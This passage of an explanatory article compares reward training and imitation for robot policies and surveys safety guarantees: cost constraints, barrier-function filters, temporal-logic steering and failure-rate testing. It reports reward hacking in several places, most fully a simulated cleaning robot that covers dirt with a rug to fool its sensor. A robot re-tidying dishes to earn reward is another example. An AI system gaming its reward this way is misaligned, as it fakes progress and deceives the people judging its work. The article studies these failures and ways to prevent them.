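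Overall success on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. The comparison with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations of every LIBERO task, uses that model's published scores.

| Test | π0.5 | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7% | 62.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
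| LIBERO-PRO, average of four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

The 0.75% figure comes from the leaderboard affected by the faulty instructions. If we replace it with the 26% from the independent re-evaluation, π0.5 averages about 60% on LIBERO-PRO and the overall gap nearly disappears. The new model would still be far ahead on new tasks and swapped positions.

It's also unclear how much of this lead comes from using rewards instead of demonstrations. The two systems have different base models and control the arm differently, and only the new one reasons at length before each move. When Tang and colleagues reduced its reasoning, its success rate on LIBERO fell to 21.9%. Reward training may mostly have taught the model to use its existing understanding of instructions.

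The results carried over to a real two-armed robot that the model had never used. After practising the same two kinds of task in simulation, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on the robot, compared with none for the untrained model. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The model also needs about four seconds of reasoning for each move, even on very fast hardware, so it is too slow to catch a falling glass.

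Leaving out demonstrations removes the risk of overfitting to them, but makes the policy depend entirely on the simulator's success check. That check may be adequate for lifting an object by 10 cm, but for tidying a kitchen it would have to cover everything the household cares about.

### Is imitation the alternative to rewards?

Skalse and colleagues suggested imitation learning as an alternative to optimising a reward. Their theorem doesn't apply to plain behaviour cloning, which doesn't maximise a return. Its training also never favours a loophole for scoring well. An imitator might put its hand between the camera and an object by accident, but fooling the evaluator wouldn't reinforce that behaviour.

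For a narrow task, imitation therefore seems to be an alternative to optimising a reward. A team can add demonstrations of recoveries to reduce drift and demonstrations in rearranged scenes to remove shortcuts, as long as it can foresee what will vary. Inverse reinforcement learning and imitation followed by reward training are not alternatives, because both end by optimising a reward. In CriticHack, training an imitator on a reward made the robot open the wrong drawer more often. A penalty for departing from the base policy can limit this, but may also prevent useful changes.

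Much of the benefit of reward training probably comes from letting the robot act, which DAgger does without a reward. Its expert can tell the robot to go around a glass even if nobody has written a penalty for breaking it. But DAgger is limited by the expert's time, since a simulator can check thousands of attempts overnight, far more than a person could correct step by step.

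## What guarantees can be given for a learned robot policy?

Engineers can give strong guarantees for a learned policy when the requirement is narrow and physical, such as not driving into a wall. They can give weaker, statistical guarantees for almost anything they can test. But no current method can guarantee that a robot trained with rewards, demonstrations or both will behave as people want in an ordinary kitchen, because nobody can write that requirement down in full.

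### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for a policy $\pi$ usually has the form

$$\text{for every } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and every } w \in W,\ \text{the run of } \pi \text{ from } x_0 \text{ under } w \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

Here $X_0$ is a set of start states, $W$ is a set of disturbances and $\varphi$ is the requirement. For a wheeled robot, $X_0$ might contain every position at least 20 cm from a wall, $W$ every push of up to 5 newtons, and $\varphi$ might be that the robot never touches a wall. A weaker version requires only that runs satisfy $\varphi$ with at least a given probability, such as 99%.

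*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three components of a safety guarantee: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound. Tests can replace the model and the proof, because the effects of the robot's actions can be observed directly in a real kitchen. The result then covers only conditions like those tested.

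The model is often the hardest part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists models with formal guarantees as a research goal and notes that they "remain challenging to construct". Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that a learned model that predicts well on average isn't enough. Such a model could predict thousands of video frames correctly and still be wrong about the moment a glass tips over.

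Some theorems about learning don't guarantee anything about a robot's behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* proves that its training method converges to a single solution, but that solution can be a bad policy. The earlier bounds on regularised optimisation and on copying errors do apply to behaviour, but they only limit how much worse the policy can be than a base policy or a demonstrator.

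### Limits on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the robot should achieve from what it should avoid. The designer writes a cost function $C$ alongside the reward $R$, and training looks for the policy that solves

$$\text{maximise } J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run and $d$ is the limit. If each collision costs 1 and $d = 0.1$, the robot may average one collision in ten runs (ignoring discounting). It may also have ten collisions in one run out of a hundred, since the average is the same.

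A common algorithm trains the policy on $R - \lambda C$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as it goes:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the robot collides too often and falls when it collides less than the limit allows.

In the button-pressing example, the arm's rough policy pressed the button slightly more often than its careful one, but collided on 60% of runs instead of 5%. If these are the only two policies, the best solution under a collision limit of 0.1 is to use the rough policy on one run in eleven. This raises the collision rate to 10% and the average reward from 9.5 to 9.54. The weight $\lambda$ settles at about 0.73, where the two policies score the same. Optimisation therefore uses the whole allowance if extra collisions earn even slightly more reward, so a designer who wants as few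 collisions as possible has to set a lower limit.

The simulated lava task in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows how much harder it is to choose penalty weights than limits. The character had to face a marker 90% of the time, and to stay out of lava and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. None of 343 combinations of hand-chosen penalties produced a policy that met all three requirements and navigated well. With a constraint that counts each step spent in lava, the designer can state the limit directly as a share of time. Spending 1% of the time in lava is acceptable for a video-game character, the paper's intended application, but the equivalent would not be acceptable for a robot near a hot stove.

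A constraint of this kind stops a policy from earning reward by often doing something the designer has listed as undesirable, but it doesn't rule out a rare disaster. In practice, engineers also use sample runs, usually in a simulator, to estimate whether the policy stays within the limit, so they need separate evidence that it does so on the real robot.

A cost limit also does not avoid Skalse's result that almost every proxy is hackable. If some policy stays strictly below the limit, so do all policies sufficiently close to it. The permitted policies therefore contain an open set, which is enough for the theorem to apply.

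### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a constraint can stop a known reward hack. A simulated robot moves around a 25-square grid with four dirty squares. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to a bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts squares that look clean, so covering dirt scores the same as removing it. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

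The remedy subtracts 2 points each time the robot covers dirt, and 2 points if it is still carrying dirt when the run ends.

| Training | Sensor score at the end | Dirt delivered, out of 4 | Times the robot covered dirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reward only | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Sensor reward with penalties | 23 | 2 | 0 |

The sensor score is identical, so an engineer who saw only that number could not tell the two policies apart.

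Osei also proves an exact relation for this world. Every square that stops looking dirty does so because the robot covered the dirt, delivered it, or picked it up and never delivered it. Over any run,

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{dirt delivered} + \text{cost},$$

where the cost counts the covered and undelivered units. If something enforces a hard limit of $K$ on the cost, the robot must deliver at least the gain minus $K$. This holds in every run, which is much stronger than a limit on the average. With $K = 0$, all apparent progress is real, though a robot that does nothing also satisfies the bound.

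Osei did not run the version with a hard limit, so the trained policy has no such guarantee. The experiment used only one layout. The remedy also included demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and extended training from 500 to 800 episodes, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

The reported figures have problems too. The paper describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt, but it reports a cost of 1 for a run with no covering, so the robot must have been carrying one undelivered unit. The first policy's sensor score must have started at 20, because the bin and the four dirty squares don't count. A final score of 23 means three squares stopped looking dirty, yet the paper reports a gain of only 2.

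The more general limitation is that Osei built the world and knew every way to fool the sensor. A robot in a real kitchen could push crumbs under the fridge, and a cost function that covered only rugs would not penalize this.

### Filters that override commands

A safety filter between the policy and the motors takes the policy's command and outputs a safe one, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes. The safety proof is about the filter's output, so it doesn't require understanding the policy, which can be a neural network.

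Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) develops conditions on how fast the state may approach the boundary of the safe set. With the simple linear version in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter requires

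$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose that a robot is $x$ metres from a wall and drives towards it at speed $v$. Let $h = x$. Since $dx/dt = -v$, the condition becomes $-v \ge -\alpha x$, or

$$v \le \alpha x.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the robot may drive at 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, and at 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm away. To see why it never reaches the wall, multiply $x$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

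$$\frac{d}{dt}\bigl(e^{\alpha t}x\bigr) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\frac{dx}{dt} + \alpha x\right) \ge 0.$$

So $e^{\alpha t}x$ never falls below its starting value, which means that $x(t) \ge x(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

The filter changes the command as little as possible. If the policy outputs a command of 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged at 2 m from the wall and cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m. For a robot with many joints, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every control step to find the closest permitted command.

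This proof assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than 0.2 m/s², it needs $0.5^2/(2 \times 0.2) = 0.625$ m to stop from 0.5 m/s, but the wall is only 0.5 m away. The simple condition doesn't work when the command controls acceleration, because such a command has no immediate effect on $dx/dt$. A filter that accounts for braking would limit the speed to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.2 \times x}$, or about 0.45 m/s at that distance. In more complicated cases, there may be no command that satisfies both the safety condition and the motors' limits. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives checks for whether such a command exists, but only for systems with linear dynamics.

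Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that the robot is then guaranteed to stay only within a relaxed version of the safe set. If a sloping floor adds up to 5 cm/s to the robot's speed, the guarantee allows $x$ to fall to −5 cm, which means the robot can hit the wall. The engineer can fix this by measuring $x$ from a line 5 cm in front of the wall, provided that the slope never adds more than 5 cm/s.

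A filter stops the robot from entering a state the engineer has marked as unsafe, whether it was heading there because of a hacked reward, accumulated copying errors, a memorised movement or anything else. But a filter that only prevents collisions would still let the robot open the wrong drawer.

### Order and deadlines

Some requirements concern the order of events, so no check on the current state alone can enforce them. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such requirements. The version called Signal Temporal Logic adds time limits and uses three main operators: $G$ for "always", $F$ for "at some point", and $U$ for "until". With time in minutes, a requirement for the kitchen robot might be

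$$\varphi = G_{[0,60]}\,\neg\text{HitsPerson}\;\wedge\;\bigl(\neg\text{Docked}\;\,U_{[0,45]}\;\text{HobChecked}\bigr)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,60]}\,\text{Docked}.$$

The robot must never hit a person during the hour. It must check the hob within 45 minutes and must not return to its charger before doing so. It must reach the charger within the hour.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, enforce formulas like this on an existing robot model without retraining it. The models they use choose from a short list of actions, such as moving 0.2 m or turning by 30°, and give each a probability. The method also needs a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the formula. At each step, it works as follows:

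1. For each possible action, predict what would happen if the robot took that action and then followed the second policy.
2. Rule out every action for which the predicted run violates the formula.
3. Choose among the remaining actions in their original proportions.

If the model gives 60% to moving forward, 30% to turning left and 10% to turning right, and moving forward is the only action that would make the robot miss its deadline, the new probabilities are 75% for left and 25% for right. Measured by KL divergence, this is the smallest change to the original probabilities that rules out moving forward.

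After any permitted action, the robot can still satisfy the formula by following the second policy. The second policy's next action is therefore permitted, so the robot always has a permitted action. The proof requires that the second policy can satisfy the formula from the start and that the robot moves exactly as predicted, with no randomness. The method also assumes a static building with a known floor plan.

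In one simulated test, the robot had to visit three regions of a house within 180 steps and avoid two others, while following the instruction "find a laptop". Yüksel and Aksaray tried three models and two ways of training the second policy, with 200 runs of each combination. All the steered runs satisfied the formula, and none of the unmodified ones did. The table shows how often the robot also found the laptop.

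| Model | How it learned | Unmodified | Steered, funnel method | Steered, TGPO method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | Imitation | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | Reward | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | Imitation, then reward | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Steering hurt the imitator most. Covariate shift would explain this, since steering takes the robot to places its demonstrations didn't cover, but three models are too few to be sure of the cause.

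Because the tests were in simulation, the perfect record mainly confirms that the program matches the proof. A real robot's wheels slip, and if each 0.2 m step covers only 0.19 m, the robot is 1.5 m behind its predicted position after 150 steps. The method also permits even actions that leave only just enough time to satisfy the formula, so the robot may put off docking until a single slip would make it late. If no permitted action remains, the robot switches to the second policy and the guarantee no longer applies.

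Under those assumptions, temporal logic stops the robot from doing the right things in the wrong order or too late. An "always" formula can also forbid particular places or events, much as a filter does.

### Counting failures

Testing needs no model of the robot. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability that it completes $n$ independent runs without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

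$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 runs, this limit is 0.99% at 95% confidence, which is the earlier figure of about 1%. One failure in those runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Runs that aren't independent provide much less evidence. Suppose the team does 30 runs on each of ten evenings, and the robot fails only in certain lighting, which changes between evenings but not during one. The 300 runs then count as only ten trials, and the limit on the failure rate is 26%.

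Choosing a policy because it passed the test also invalidates the calculation. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If a team trains 20 policies this bad, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The team should therefore test its chosen policy again on new runs.

Demonstrating a very low failure rate takes far more testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without needing intervention, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is only probable because a car that fails exactly that often has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. For 95% confidence, the car would need to drive about three million miles without a failure. They also note that the result could stop applying if other drivers became more aggressive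 around such cars.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of testing needed, but only if the parts fail independently. If two sensors each miss a person's hand once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, both will miss it once in a million times. But if a tenth of each sensor's misses happen in the dark, when both fail together, both will miss it at least once in 10,000 times.

Tests can reveal failures that nobody thought to forbid, including shortcuts and reward hacks, if they are scored on what really happened. They often miss rare disasters. A robot that starts a fire once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of completing 300 runs without one. Deliberately creating dangerous situations would reveal more, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe. It recommends combining many simulated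 tests with fewer real ones, and counting failures separately by severity.

### Valid proofs about the wrong thing

A robot can satisfy every constraint and still hack its reward, as the one that unpacks and re-tidies the same dishes did. That robot would also satisfy $\varphi$, because none of the formula's three parts is about dishes. The designer could add a requirement that the counter be clear by the end of the hour, but the robot could then unpack dishes for the first 50 minutes and clear them away in the last ten.

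Translating an instruction into a formula can also go wrong. Suppose a person says "check the hob before you go back to your charger", and a language model translates this as

$$F_{[0,60]}\,\text{HobChecked}\;\wedge\;F_{[0,60]}\,\text{Docked}.$$

A robot that docks first and checks the hob half an hour later satisfies this formula. The proof would be valid but would cover a different task. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) shows that language models can translate written task descriptions into formal ones without examples. That makes formal methods much easier to use, but a person still has to check the translation.

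Even a correct formula depends on perception. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* by Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), a robot carries out temporal-logic instructions by combining movements learned from demonstrations. The method assumes a known function that determines from the robot's state which statements are true, such as "the light is on". This function is easy to write in a simulator, but a real robot needs a detector, which can mistake a lit hob for one that is off.

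Li and colleagues learned these detectors from labelled data instead. On a simulated task of revealing and lifting a green box, their robot scored 0.61 out of 1, although it did better on most of their other tasks. They acknowledge that the formal language is unambiguous only if its basic terms are, and that ambiguity in those terms remains a concern.

Engineers can combine a proof with a statistical bound. Suppose they have proved that a filter stops the robot whenever its detector registers a person, and the detector missed nobody in 300 independent test approaches. They can then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the robot will stop on at least about 99% of similar approaches. Although the proof is exact, this guarantee is no stronger than the evidence about the detector.

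### Formal requirements for a general-purpose robot

Sinha and colleagues argue that formal methods are inadequate for robots meant to do almost any household job. Traditional robot safety is concisely defined as staying out of unsafe physical states, which is why filters and similar methods can give strong assurances on drones, cars and legged robots. But a household robot must also avoid giving peanuts to someone with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater or mixing bleach with ammonia. Whether an action is safe depends on what the objects are, who is present and what is likely to happen later. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such rules, and extremely hard even to define a state that contains all the information those rules would require.

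This seems right, and better proofs wouldn't solve the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI systems with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to below 0.4%. But it is fairly easy to say what a bridge must do, while Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is hard to define formally. They suggest that a system could use several specifications, or learn a range of them. A learned specification could contain errors, much as a learned reward can.

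A monitor could also use a vision-language model to judge whether each proposed action is safe. It could recognise the blanket on the heater without a specific rule. But Sinha and colleagues note that a monitor for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding of safety as broad as the robot's range of tasks. Engineers can test such a monitor but can't prove that it recognises every danger. A robot can also ask a person when it is unsure, though too many questions would defeat the purpose of having the robot.

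Supporters of formal methods can reply that a few hard limits are worth having even if they cover only a small part of what people want. A limit on speed near people makes many accidents less severe, including ones that nobody foresaw. The limit also works the same way whether the robot misread an instruction, hacked its reward or drifted off its demonstrated path. The line between physical and semantic safety isn't sharp, either. Engineers may not be able to define fire safety in general, but they can forbid the robot to put anything except a pan on the hob, as long as it can recognise pans.

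Hard limits also rule out some useful tasks. A robot that may never press hard can't cut a pumpkin, and one that may never touch a person can't help someone out of a chair. Proofs are also scarcest for the tasks that make up most of a household robot's work. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) finds weak formal support for long manipulation tasks with a lot of physical contact. It is much easier to prove that an arm will stay away from a wall than to prove that its grip on a glass will stay both firm and gentle.

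Hard limits therefore work best for harms that are severe, easy to define physically and rarely necessary for the job, such as hitting a person at speed. Engineers have to rely on testing for wrong drawers and badly stacked plates. The peanuts are the hardest case, because the harm is severe but no limit on speed or force would prevent it.
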